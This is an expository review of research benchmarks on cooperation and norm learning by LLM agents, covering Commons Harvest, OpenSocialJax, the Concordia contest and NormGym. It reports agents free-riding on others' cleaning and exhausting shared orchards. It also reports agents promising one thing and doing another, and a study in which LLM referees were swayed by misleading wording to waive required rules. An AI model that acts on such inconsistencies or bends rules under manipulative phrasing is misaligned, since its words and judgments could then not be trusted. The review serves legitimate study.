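Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, compared groups of GPT-4 agents with groups of people in Commons Harvest. Each group shared six trees with a bot that harvested greedily throughout. The researchers also disrupted the orchard one, two or three times per game. In each disruption, every apple on a tree with more than one apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of disappearing, which gave nine levels of disruption. In the groups that could communicate, people exchanged short voice messages and agents could write up to 50 words at each step.

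The researchers scored each group on how well it withstood the disruptions. They compared four quantities (apples left, trees alive, how equally the players ate and how regularly they ate) with an undisturbed baseline, then combined the results with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest. A group that matched the baseline on everything except trees alive, where it reached 0.2, would score 0.5 overall, although the ordinary average would be 0.8.

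People scored well at all nine levels, and talking helped them only a little. When the agents could not talk, their scores fell sharply as the disruptions got worse. With talk, their scores held up at several of the middle levels and were low mainly when disruptions were both frequent and severe.

The main difference was that the agents tended to eat all the apples, while people left some on the trees at the end. Since both ate at similar rates, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the agents, spared the last apples. They did not measure this directly, but a follow-up fits. When only people played, in a game four times as long and with slower regrowth, the number of apples fell to about a quarter of the maximum, yet around 60% of the trees survived.

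It is less clear that the people had a norm. The researchers had told them that a tree disappears when somebody takes its last apple, so each person could have decided to leave the last apple without considering what others expected. Neither people nor agents spent much of their talk proposing or agreeing on rules. The nearest thing to evidence of enforcement is that food was shared slightly less equally when groups could talk, possibly because the players were keeping the bot away from the trees.

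The order of the levels also weakens the comparison. Every group played the nine levels from mildest to most severe, so difficulty and experience increased together. People may have kept their scores up partly by getting better at the game. The agents carried written reflections from one level to the next, but evidently did not learn enough from them to keep pace. Because GPT-4 is an old model, the size of the gap is also weak evidence about current models.

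### OpenSocialJax: rules that no model has seen before

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) rebuilt Clean Up and Commons Harvest so that important rules are hidden and differ from one game to the next, which means a model cannot have memorised the answers in training. Much newer models still failed to save the orchard in this version.

In the new version of Clean Up, the river contains waste in five colours and three shades. Dark waste has to become medium, then light, before an agent can clear it. There are four kinds of basic tool, and the last two that an agent picked up, in order, determine what its beam does. That gives 16 ordered pairs. Seven of them work: one lightens dark waste, one lightens medium waste, and five each clear light waste of one colour. The number of ways to assign seven different effects to 16 pairs is

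16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600.

An individual game is easier than this number makes it seem. One colour dominates each river, so a team mostly needs three of the seven recipes.

In the new version of Commons Harvest, apples come in five colours and pass through three stages: unripe, ripe and overripe. Each colour has one hidden ranking of the stages by the reward for eating the apple and another by how quickly the apple grows back. Three stages have six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations per colour and 36⁵ = 60,466,176 for all five colours.

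Five agents play together for five trials of up to 400 steps each. The map and the hidden rules stay the same throughout. The agents cannot talk or see each other's scores. For each agent, the program keeps one list of what the agent has learned from its own actions and another of what the agent has seen the others do. Each agent also keeps its own notes, which it condenses after every trial into a short list of lessons for the next.

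The instructions leave out the recipes and the payoffs but describe the social dilemma. Agents read that cleaning helps everyone but only the apples an agent eats itself count towards its score, and that a patch eaten bare never recovers.

Guo and colleagues tested eight models, first in teams of five copies of the same model, with three sets of hidden rules per game. The table shows how each model's cleaning changed between the second and fifth trials, and how the model performed in the orchard.

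| Model | Total cleaning, trial 2 to trial 5 | Apple payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Points per agent in the orchard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fell slightly | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Fell | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Fell | 63% | 42% | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Fell | 72% | 46% | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Fell | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
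| GLM-5.3-Flash | Fell slightly | 73% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Stayed high | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Rose | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |

The agents were fairly good at finding the hidden rules. Most spent between a fifth and a third of the first Clean Up trial experimenting, and within two trials they had found nearly all the recipes they would ever learn. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 ate their first apple at step 157 of the first trial and at about step 47 in later ones. In the orchard, the models differed much less in what they knew than in how they used it. GPT-6-Sol's agents knew slightly more of the payoffs than Claude's but were much less willing to wait for an apple to reach its best stage.

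### Who cleans the river?

To measure how widely a team shares the cleaning, Guo and colleagues use the effective number of cleaners,

1 / Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is agent i's share of all the waste that the team cleared. If five agents each clear a fifth, the squares add up to 0.2 and the effective number is 5. If one agent does everything, it is 1. With shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the squares add up to 0.415, so the effective number is about 2.4, even though all five agents did some cleaning.

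This number tended to fall from trial to trial for every model except Qwen3.5-4B. The fall alone does not prove free-riding, because a team in which two agents clean and three harvest may have divided the work sensibly. The measure also counts only waste that an agent clears completely. In the second trial of one GPT-6-Sol game, an agent watched one teammate lighten the dark waste, another then lighten the medium waste, and a third clear what was left. Only the third teammate's work counted, although all three contributed.

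Total cleaning is therefore better evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 agents kept cleaning at a high rate, and their scores held or rose, which suggests a division of labour. One Claude agent noted which teammates were lightening waste and decided to clear the light waste they left behind. But GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents cleaned noticeably less and earned less in later trials, so they were leaving necessary work undone.

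The agents' notes show how this happened. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent recorded after the second trial that it had eaten 39 apples without going near the river. A teammate recorded that it had cleared 49 squares of waste and eaten nothing. Each agent sees only its own apple count, so the first had good reason to think its strategy was excellent. It concluded, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting," a strategy that fails when too many agents adopt it.

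The drift may be partly due to the instructions, which tell each agent that only its own apples count. An agent that stops cleaning is pursuing the goal it was given. The group also had no way to object, since the agents could not speak and the instructions for this game describe a beam that affects waste but do not mention using it on another player.

Yet a convention would have been useful in this game. Guo and colleagues ran it with GPT-6-Luna agents, instructing some to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. A selfish agent among four cooperators earned more than an agent in a fully cooperative team. But a lone cooperator among selfish agents earned more than it would have by being selfish too, because no apples grow unless someone cleans. So even a selfish agent should clean if nobody else will, and since the agents are copies of one another, it hardly matters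 which one does. A rota would settle who cleans, as would a rule that the agent nearest the river does it.

### An orchard that never lasts

None of the eight models kept the orchard alive for a full trial. Most stripped it early in every trial and scored little better than a simple program that eats whatever it can reach. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better at first. After one early trial, a Claude agent wrote that it and another agent had killed a patch by eating all the apples, and resolved never to take the last three apples of a patch. This rule would have made a good convention, but the other agents did not adopt it.

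Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial, then died sooner again in later trials. From the third trial on, nearly all of its agents had concluded that holding back was pointless. One of them wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do." Its rivals were four copies of the same model, and they were reaching the same conclusion about it.

This resembles the conditional preference central to Bicchieri's account of norms. The agents were willing to hold back while they expected others to do the same, and stopped holding back when that expectation failed. In the fisheries, agents could restore that expectation by talking or by pointing to a published list of catches. Here they had only what they happened to see, and an agent that sees a bare patch can't tell whether one greedy player emptied it or five players each took slightly too much.

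Guo and colleagues also ran games in which Claude shared the map with DeepSeek, GLM, GPT-6-Sol and the larger Qwen. At the river, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen nearly stopped. Claude's agent noticed that one player never cleaned, but kept cleaning anyway. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. However, the models that cleaned least gained the most, and Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself.

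In the orchard, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, though it still chose them at their most valuable stage. One of its agents wrote, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The mixed team stripped the trees as fast as teams of the weaker models did, and Claude's score fell to about the level of the others. The difference between the two games makes sense, because one agent can clean a river for everybody but can't save a patch from four others that keep eating from it.

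Each game had only three sets of hidden rules, so small differences between the models mean little. The finding that teams exhaust the orchard is much firmer, because every team did so.

### What the agents learn from one another

The tens of millions of rule sets make *OpenSocialJax* a demanding test of discovery, but the hidden rules all determine how the world works. An agent could learn every recipe by experimenting alone on an empty map, and no other agent objects if it picks up the tools in the wrong order. The experiment shows that current models can guess an unfamiliar rule, test the guess and remember the results for hundreds of steps. An agent would need those skills to learn a norm, so a failure to learn one in a similar setting would be hard to attribute to memory or to a general inability to infer rules.

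The agents mostly learn from each other how to defect. They see that others will clean, so they don't need to, or that others will strip the trees, so they had better hurry. These conclusions are often accurate, and an agent that draws them is in a sense adapting to its community. But eating fast is not a convention. In the tests with assigned attitudes, a selfish agent in the orchard earned more than a cooperative one however many of the others cooperated, so the agents had a reason to be greedy that didn't depend on precedent. It isn't a norm either, since no one punishes an agent for eating too little.

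An agent that watches only how the people or machines around it behave will pick up their bad habits as readily as their rules. To tell the two apart, it has to notice what others object to, and in most of these games objections are rare, ambiguous or impossible.

Agents in the orchard game could object to another player's behavior by zapping it. The target returns to a starting point and loses at least 12 steps, but no points. One Claude agent in a mixed game identified the player who was doing most of the damage and zapped it, then noted that "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." Player E would have had trouble interpreting the zaps, because agents also zapped each other when there was nothing to punish. In a published extract from a GPT-6-Sol game, two agents had sent one player back to the start three times between them in the first 40 steps, when it had eaten just five apples. Its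 only note by then was about which cyan apples give fewer points.

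## The Concordia contest: visitors among agents with settled habits

In Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, everything agents see and do is written in English, so they can object in any words they like, whereas a player in the orchard could only fire a beam. A language model, rather than a fixed program alone, decides what happens when an agent acts, including whether anyone minds. In 2024, researchers used Concordia for a public contest that placed unfamiliar agents in groups with their own ways of playing. Following conventions was one of the skills they hoped to test.

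### How a turn works

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, 2023) borrowed Concordia's design from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In these games, players say what their characters try to do, and a person called the game master says what happens as a result. In Concordia, the game master is a language model.

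The agents are language models too. Before acting, an agent typically answers three questions: what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person does in that situation. The questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, and they suit the study of norms because they are about what is appropriate rather than what brings the greatest benefit.

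Suppose that Dana, a newcomer to the café with two doors, wants to go home. Her model writes that she slips out by the right-hand door, but this is only an attempt. The game master reads it alongside a record of where everyone is and what has happened so far, and writes an event statement, perhaps that Dana leaves by the right-hand door while a man at the window shakes his head. It updates any quantities the experimenters chose to track, such as Dana's money, and can reject an attempt that breaks their rules, such as spending more than she has. Finally, it writes what each character observed. If it judges that Dana had her back to the window, her next prompt will not mention the man.

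In slightly simplified notation, let a be the attempt and z the game master's description of the world. The event e and the observation oᵢ that player i then receives are

e ~ p(· | z, a) and oᵢ ~ p(· | z′),

where z′ is the description after the event and p is the language model's probability distribution over possible texts. Both are random draws, so the same exit could earn a frown in one run and pass without comment in the next.

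### Residents and visitors

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. As in Melting Pot, the submitted agent was in the majority in resident scenarios and in the minority in visitor scenarios. According to Smith and colleagues, a visitor scenario with cooperative background agents measures how well the visitor can identify and conform to the group's norms and conventional behaviour.

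This covers only some norms. Smith and colleagues want a visitor to change its behaviour only to adopt a better pattern of cooperation. An agent could meet that standard and still ignore every silly rule, such as one about which colour of hat to wear, because following such a rule makes nobody better off. The background strategies they list (naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation) are also broad dispositions, not customs peculiar to one group, so a visitor that recognises a stubborn partner has learned about that partner but has not necessarily learned a norm.

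### Five worlds, one of them about conventions

The contest used five substrates. Before it began, the designers tagged each one with the abilities they thought an agent would need there.

| World | What the agents do | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Play short games with other contestants, with time to talk before each decision | Convention following, discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
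| Pub Coordination | Agree with friends on a pub, although tastes differ and a pub may unexpectedly be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Choose each day between working and striking for higher pay | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
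| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

Reality Show is the only world tagged "convention following", which the designers define as adopting shared norms, rules or patterns of coordination that emerge through interaction. Its contestants play three classic games: the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each does best if the other swerves, and both crash if neither does. In the stag hunt, hunters catch a stag only if enough of them take part, but anyone can catch a hare alone.

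Suppose a visitor joins contestants who cooperate with anyone who has kept their promises and defect against anyone who has broken one, but nobody explains this to the visitor. In the first conversation, everyone promises to cooperate, and then one contestant defects. To discover the convention, the visitor would have to remember who promised what, compare it with what they did, and notice how the others treat the promise-breaker in later games. The group has a norm about promises, in Hadfield and Weingast's sense, if contestants who lost nothing also refuse to cooperate with the promise-breaker. Retaliation by the cheated partner alone may be a private grudge.

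But a visitor could also do well without noticing any of this. An agent that keeps its word and cooperates for as long as others do would fit in from the first round, as it would in most cooperative groups. Chicken is a better test because the choice of which driver gives way is arbitrary. If the residents took turns, or always let the contestant in the red car go first, a visitor could learn the custom only by watching them or being told.

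As in the naming game, the agents may also be drawing on the literature in their training data. Vezhnevets and colleagues had warned against simply asking a language model to play the prisoner's dilemma, and noted that many researchers would hide the incentives inside a different story. A television show is one such story, but a model that recognizes the underlying game can still use a textbook strategy, whatever the other contestants do.

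### The contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, organised the contest with Google DeepMind and several universities for NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams submitted an agent for the final evaluation.

Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, which was small even then. This kept teams with more money from buying a better model. Entrants wrote only the code around it, which controls what the agent remembers, what questions it answers before acting and how it compares its options. Entrants also did not know which characters their agents would play or whom they would meet, a condition the organisers called a veil of ignorance.

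During development, teams could test their agents on public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 new ones, set in the same five worlds but with changes to the time, place, number of players and background agents. The five best submissions then played one another, along with a baseline called the rational agent.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0, the theoretical minimum for a scenario, to 1, the theoretical maximum. This does not mean the agents achieved 43% of the available cooperation. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays 5 points to a lone defector, 3 to each player for mutual cooperation, 1 to each for mutual defection and nothing to a lone cooperator. If the scale runs from the least to the most that one player can earn, a contestant in a perfectly cooperative pair scores only 0.6. Scores varied greatly between scenarios, and the average in one approached 0.9.

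Only five agents clearly beat the rational agent, which was the organisers' best baseline. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a short report from March 2025, the organisers had counted 15 submissions that did better than this baseline, but most of their leads were small enough to be due to chance.

Taehun Cha of Korea University won with an agent designed to infer the common ground between the other agents while still pursuing its own profit. It was among the entries closest to a visitor that looks for what a group shares. Sherlock, from a team called CCAIS, was even more directly relevant. It looked for possible colluders to work out whether it was a resident or a visitor, and switched strategy accordingly. It finished 23rd of 26, below the rational agent. The idea may still have been sound, because a small model that often misjudges the agents around it would do better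 without switching.

How well an agent did also depended on which other agents it played with. MegaMind, which picked a different "expert" personality to counter each set of opponents, ranked first in the main evaluation. It led the rational agent by 111 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which implies that it would come out ahead in about 65% of pairings. But in the final round among the best agents, it came last, below the rational agent.

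### What the convention tag measured

Smith and colleagues fitted a beta regression, a statistical model suited to scores between 0 and 1, to find out which abilities the agents lacked. The model predicts scores from the tags, and each tag can raise or lower the expected score by a different amount for each agent. Five tags each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: convention following, persuasion, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The designers chose the tags before anyone competed, so they could not have tailored them to the results.

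That precaution leaves a more basic problem. In the table of worlds, Reality Show and Labor Collective Action have the same tags except for convention following. A model that adds up the effects of tags therefore estimates the effect of convention following as the difference between agents' results in these two worlds, adjusted by the model's prior assumptions. But the worlds also differ in other ways. Reality Show has three abstract games, while Labor Collective Action has a strike, with a boss, a labour organiser and several days of wages. If agents found Chicken confusing, or if the theoretical maximum was harder to reach in Reality Show, the lower scores would appear in the regression as an effect of convention following.

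The other tags are even harder to separate. The eight tags appear in only five combinations, so the scores alone are not enough to estimate all eight effects. For example, coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only in Pub Coordination and always together.

Smith and colleagues take the mostly negative effects as a sign that the benchmark tests the abilities it was meant to test. This is weak evidence that it tests convention following, since a world that was hard for any reason would give its tags a negative effect. Two visitor scenarios that differed only in the residents' custom would provide better evidence. If the residents gave way to the red car in one and to the blue car in the other, a visitor that behaved the same way in both would have learned nothing from them, however many points it earned.

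A visitor can also score low despite recognizing a norm. Entrants found that their agents often said one thing and did another, so an agent could have identified the norm, promised to follow it and then failed to do so. The model also sometimes produced text unrelated to the game. Several entrants reported much higher scores in the development scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to particular situations. If so, the final scores partly reflect how the teams prepared, not only what such agents can do.

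### Cooperating without learning from anyone

A high score is just as hard to interpret, because an agent may cooperate for reasons unrelated to the others around it. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) showed this with newer models, partly by accident, in *Same Method, Different Task*. They told groups of four agents that each group shared a self-renewing store of materials, much like the lake in GovSim. But their program granted every request in full, the store could never run out for good, and nothing one agent took affected the others.

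In one version, each agent began with a reserve of 50 units and paid 20 units in each of eight periods. To stay solvent, it had to take an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units per period. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 13.4, and 13 of 60 went bankrupt, as did 25% of the agents based on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 32% of those based on Amazon's Nova Pro. The bankrupt agents could have stayed solvent by taking more, which would have harmed no one.

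Downes and colleagues think the agents were following the cooperative story they had been told rather than the payoffs in the program. They call this suggestive rather than a test, since the environment had no real dilemma. The agents also had good reason to be cautious if they thought the shared store might collapse, even if it never could. Still, an observer who saw only their restraint might have concluded that the groups had a norm, although members could hardly have learned one from how the others treated the store.

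### What newer models would change

Gemma 2 is now very old, so the contest is poor evidence of how well a current model would fit in with a group. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use Concordia, but for other questions. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) simulates psychology experiments, still with Gemma 2, and *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) studies corruption by comparing several models in the roles of government institutions.

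Results from other games suggest that the choice of model would matter a great deal. In *Agent Island*, 49 models played 999 games involving cooperation, conflict and persuasion. GPT-5.5 had an estimated skill of 5.64, and the next best model, GPT-5.2, had 3.10. But a winner-take-all game rewards outmanoeuvring a group as much as fitting in with it, so a model that ranks high there may not make a good visitor.

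Better models might even score lower in parts of Reality Show. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reason first. This seems to contradict the excessive restraint that Downes and colleagues saw. Models may be responding to how a game is described, defecting in a bare one-off dilemma because that is the textbook answer and showing restraint in a story about a shared store. If so, a visitor's behaviour in Reality Show might depend more on the wording of the scenario than on the contestants it meets. Varying the two separately would show which matters more.

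### The game master's own conventions

A stronger model would not solve a problem peculiar to Concordia, which is that a language model also acts as referee. In Melting Pot, code determines what a zap does, and a player has been punished only if someone has zapped them. It is less clear whether Dana was punished. The man at the window may have shaken his head because the experimenters gave the regulars a rule about the right-hand door. Or there may have been no such rule, and the game master may have added the man because stories about someone slipping out of a café often include a disapproving onlooker.

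In the second case, Dana has met a convention that nobody specified. She may learn it, and the researchers may then count her as wrong for avoiding a door that their design left open. The opposite error is just as likely with an arbitrary norm. If the experimenters decide that customers must hum before ordering, a game master trained on many descriptions of cafés, none of which mention humming, may let a silent customer order without any reaction. Such a referee will tend to enforce familiar conventions and neglect invented ones, but testing whether an agent can learn something new requires enforcing the invented ones.

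In the contest, a language model also assigned the scores, based on the game master's account of events. The published requirements name no model other than Gemma 2, so the same model probably played the visitor, determined the results of its actions and scored its performance. An agent could then appear socially skilled because the model judging it makes the same assumptions. If the model tends to treat an apology as mending a broken promise, the visitor will apologise, the game master may write that the others are no longer angry, and the score will rise, whatever the residents' strategy was.

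A visitor might also influence the referee through its choice of words. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, tested this in a horror role-playing game whose rules require a dice roll for risky actions. They gave 22 models short situations, each in four wordings, and asked whether the player needed to roll. The player might say plainly, "I try to climb the wall", claim to be an expert, offer a plausible but irrelevant reason such as the roughness of the bricks, or announce success. Experienced human game masters had checked that the wording did not change the right answer.

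The models waived a required roll an average of about 9% of the time. GPT-5.4 waived it for 8% of plain statements but 43% of those with an irrelevant reason. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes than GPT-5, but the later GPT-5.5 made far fewer than either. Claude Sonnet 5 made mistakes in about 3% of cases. These were isolated decisions, and three of the wordings were designed to mislead, so the rates may be lower in ordinary play. But Dana's attempt to "slip out" has the same form as a player's announcement of success, because it describes the exit as unnoticed before the game master has decided whether anyone noticed.

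In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025), which introduces the second version of Concordia, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues explain that designers can let the game master invent freely, hold it to hard-coded rules or choose anything in between. They add that a scenario cannot serve every purpose equally well. A game master that improvises makes for a better story, but a fair comparison between agents needs one that treats the same act the same way each time.

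The corruption study uses a game master that the researchers call strictly reactive, which resolves actions but introduces no corrupt offers or other events of its own. It intervenes structurally only to stop one agent from forcing another to act without consent. This is also a rule about acceptable behaviour, but the researchers chose it and stated it openly. The Concordia simulation in *Doing Things with Words* (2025) instead includes a component that determines whether and how an action affects other agents. In a study of norms, such a component could end up determining what counts as an offence.

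Experimenters could check for invented conventions by rerunning the café scenario with background agents whose instructions say either door is fine. If Dana still received frowns at the right-hand door, the game master would probably have invented them.

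## NormGym: a newcomer and a hidden rule in a grid world

Li, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues built NormGym to test whether a newcomer can work out an arbitrary norm by watching what a community's members do and which of their moves are penalized. Ordinary code flags every breach, whether or not the rule makes sense. In Concordia, a language model decided whether anyone minded what an agent did, so an invented rule could easily go unenforced.

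The world is a grid of 11 rows and 15 columns seen from above, with ten layouts that include a café, a bank, a library and a post office. Six to ten agents, including the newcomer, share the grid, and each wears an orange, green or blue shirt that shows its social group. Each agent has two errands to do in order, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. At each step, an agent moves one square or waits. Route-planning programs control the background agents. Most of these agents know the norm and plan routes that follow it, but while the newcomer is learning, one background agent ignores the norm and takes the shortest route, so the newcomer can see some violations.

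### Fifty arbitrary norms

Each community has one of 50 norms, which belong to four families.

| Family | Norms | What decides whether a move is allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | The square the agent enters | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when the agent moves | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | Where the others in a queue are standing | The queue goes one step left from the counter, then straight back |
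| Allocation | 11 | Who is using a shared resource, or whose turn it is | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

These are silly rules that a newcomer is unlikely to have seen in its training text, such as queuing in a zigzag away from the counter or walking only on even-numbered turns.

A single observation seldom reveals the norm. Suppose a newcomer in an orange shirt leaves by the left door and a red X appears over it, which is how NormGym marks anyone who breaks the norm. The norm might forbid everyone from using that door, or only people in orange. If the newcomer then sees someone in blue use the door without getting a mark, the ban doesn't apply to everyone.

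### The price of a breach

Nothing in the world physically prevents a breach. After every move, the program sets w to 1 if the norm permits the move and to 0 if it doesn't. The sanction signal is

ω = 1 − w,

so it is 1 exactly when the agent has broken the norm. The red X then appears for one step, where everyone can see it. The newcomer's reward for the step is

R = R_task − λω,

where λ, the penalty, is 20 points. The task part pays 10 points for each errand and deducts 0.1 points per step. Bumping into someone costs another 5 points.

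A newcomer that finishes both errands in 30 steps without a breach or a collision scores 20 − 3 = 17 points. One breach lowers the score to −3, and two lower it to −23. Standing still for the entire 100-step test scores −10, so a newcomer that expects to break the norm twice would do better not to move.

### What the newcomer is told

The instructions tell the newcomer that "a social norm may apply, but its description is not provided". They give the size of the penalty, explain what a red X means and state that the goal of the learning stage is to infer the norm. At every step, the model must write down its reasoning, its next action, its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

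The newcomer therefore knows that a norm exists but not what it requires. Normative competence, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses the term, starts with detecting sanctions, and much of that work is done for the newcomer because it is told what a sanction looks like. It still has to work out which feature of a move caused the mark and act on the answer.

### Learning and testing

The newcomer has 200 steps in the café to learn the norm. Agents that finish their errands leave, and others replace them. The newcomer also comes back with new errands and keeps its memory.

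After step 200, the program freezes the newcomer's last guess and includes it in the prompts for six tests. Three take place in the café with new positions and errands, and three in a layout the newcomer has never seen. In each set of three, the newcomer wears each shirt colour once. With 50 norms, that makes 300 tests per model.

Li and colleagues arranged every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. For example, if the bottom door is off limits, they send the newcomer to a seat near it. A route planner that doesn't know the norm finishes all its errands but fails every test. An agent could avoid breaking the norm by never going anywhere, so a test counts as a "joint success" only if the newcomer finishes both errands without breaking the norm.

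### How well the models did

The table shows joint success in the café by family, followed by the overall figures. The last two rows are reference points.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
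| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol does more than twice as well when it is told the norm, so most of its failures come from not having learned it. The difference is largest for queues. The model rarely works out the shape of a crooked queue on its own, but it can follow one when told the norm, which raises its score from 20.8% to 91.7%.

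All three models kept most of their success when they moved to a new layout, which suggests they had learned more than a route through the café.

Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. They completed at most half of their errands, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they handle norms in particular. They also obstructed the background agents, which needed more steps to finish their own errands.

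Claude's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could well be due to chance. Each model had one learning run per norm, and all six tests of a norm depend on the belief from that run, so the 300 tests provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Current models could also do better than 55.3%. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and the Claude and GPT agents that stripped the orchard in *OpenSocialJax* are newer than the ones tested here.

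### The human score

Li and colleagues recruited 50 people online and gave each of them two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The human score of 88% (22 of the 25 norms) counts only the best performer on each norm, so it should not be treated as a typical person's score when compared with the best model's 55.3%.

The best of four participants can score much higher than a typical one. If everyone had a 41% chance of mastering any given norm, the best of four would master it about 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). The average participant may therefore have done no better than Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues present the figure as a check that the tests are solvable, and it works well as one for most of the norms, but there were three in the café that nobody solved.

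### Learning mainly from one's own mistakes

To track learning, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how closely each newcomer's stated guess matched the true norm at each of the 200 steps, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (the same rule). The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off well below 7, even though the newcomers kept breaking norms and receiving penalties.

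Li and colleagues found that guesses improved most after the newcomer itself broke a rule, less after it saw someone else break one, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most of the human participants, by contrast, reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes.

The ratings are probably good enough to support this. Thirty people checked 300 of them and agreed with about 70%, though they saw the judge's score and reasons first, which may have made them more likely to agree.

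A good learner should show some asymmetry. In the earlier café calculation, one rebuke was far more informative than one uneventful exit, and a newcomer sees many more permitted moves than breaches. The average permitted move should therefore change its guess very little, even if it learns a lot from all of them together. The gap between how it responds to its own breaches and to other people's is harder to justify, because a red X over someone else is just as certain a sign that the norm forbids that move, and the newcomer incurs no penalty.

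### 173 moves that changed nothing

One learning run of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the problem goes beyond reasonable caution. By step 40, the model had wrongly concluded that nobody may move within six squares of a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps, the other agents made 173 moves that this rule would forbid, and none drew a penalty. The model kept its belief until step 96, when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

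NormGym punishes every breach, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the rule. The instructions do not state this, so the model could not rule out from them that many breaches go unnoticed. But even if the community caught only one breach in ten, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be 0.9¹⁷³, or about 1 in 80 million.

Li and colleagues take results like this as a sign that current models can't make good use of evidence about other people. Their appendices suggest some narrower explanations.

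### What the newcomer could remember

The newcomer's memory holds only the ten most recent steps in full, so GPT-5.6 Sol could never have reviewed all 173 moves together. But the other agents made about three such moves per step, so roughly 30 were in its memory at any time. At a detection rate of one in ten, 30 moves in a row would go unpunished only about 4% of the time, so the short memory only partly explains the failure.

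A more serious concern is that the program records the newcomer's violations more fully than anyone else's. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the next prompt includes a written mention of it. The memory marks the step as a violation and keeps up to five such steps after they have dropped out of the ten-step window. When someone else breaks the norm, the published prompt contains no words about it. A red X appears in the picture for one step, and the memory afterwards lists only where everyone stood. Unless the model mentioned the X in its own reasoning or its guess, it has no record that anyone was punished.

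The same goes for moves that draw no penalty. The memory shows that the others moved but not that they got away with it.

The newcomer thus has a lasting written record of its own mistakes but sees everyone else's only briefly. Even a model that learned equally well from both kinds of evidence would probably show some asymmetry. Li and colleagues report no run in which the text also listed the others' moves and penalties. That would be the obvious way to test how much of the asymmetry comes from the model rather than from this difference in records.

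### What the newcomer could see

The others' penalties appear only in the picture, so the newcomer also has to see them there. Models are bad at reading grids. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) asked three leading models from early 2026 which squares were black in pictures of 15-by-15 grids. The models classified between 60% and 73% of the squares correctly, no better than if they had called every square white. When characters such as "#" replaced the black squares, accuracy rose to between 84% and 91%.

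In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models copy out coloured grids. On a 12-by-12 grid with three colours, Qwen3-VL-8B identified 35% of the squares correctly and Gemini 3 Flash identified 99%, where guessing would give 33%. Qwen3-VL-8B is also one of the small models that hardly ever succeeded in NormGym, and difficulty reading the grid from an image may be a large part of the reason.

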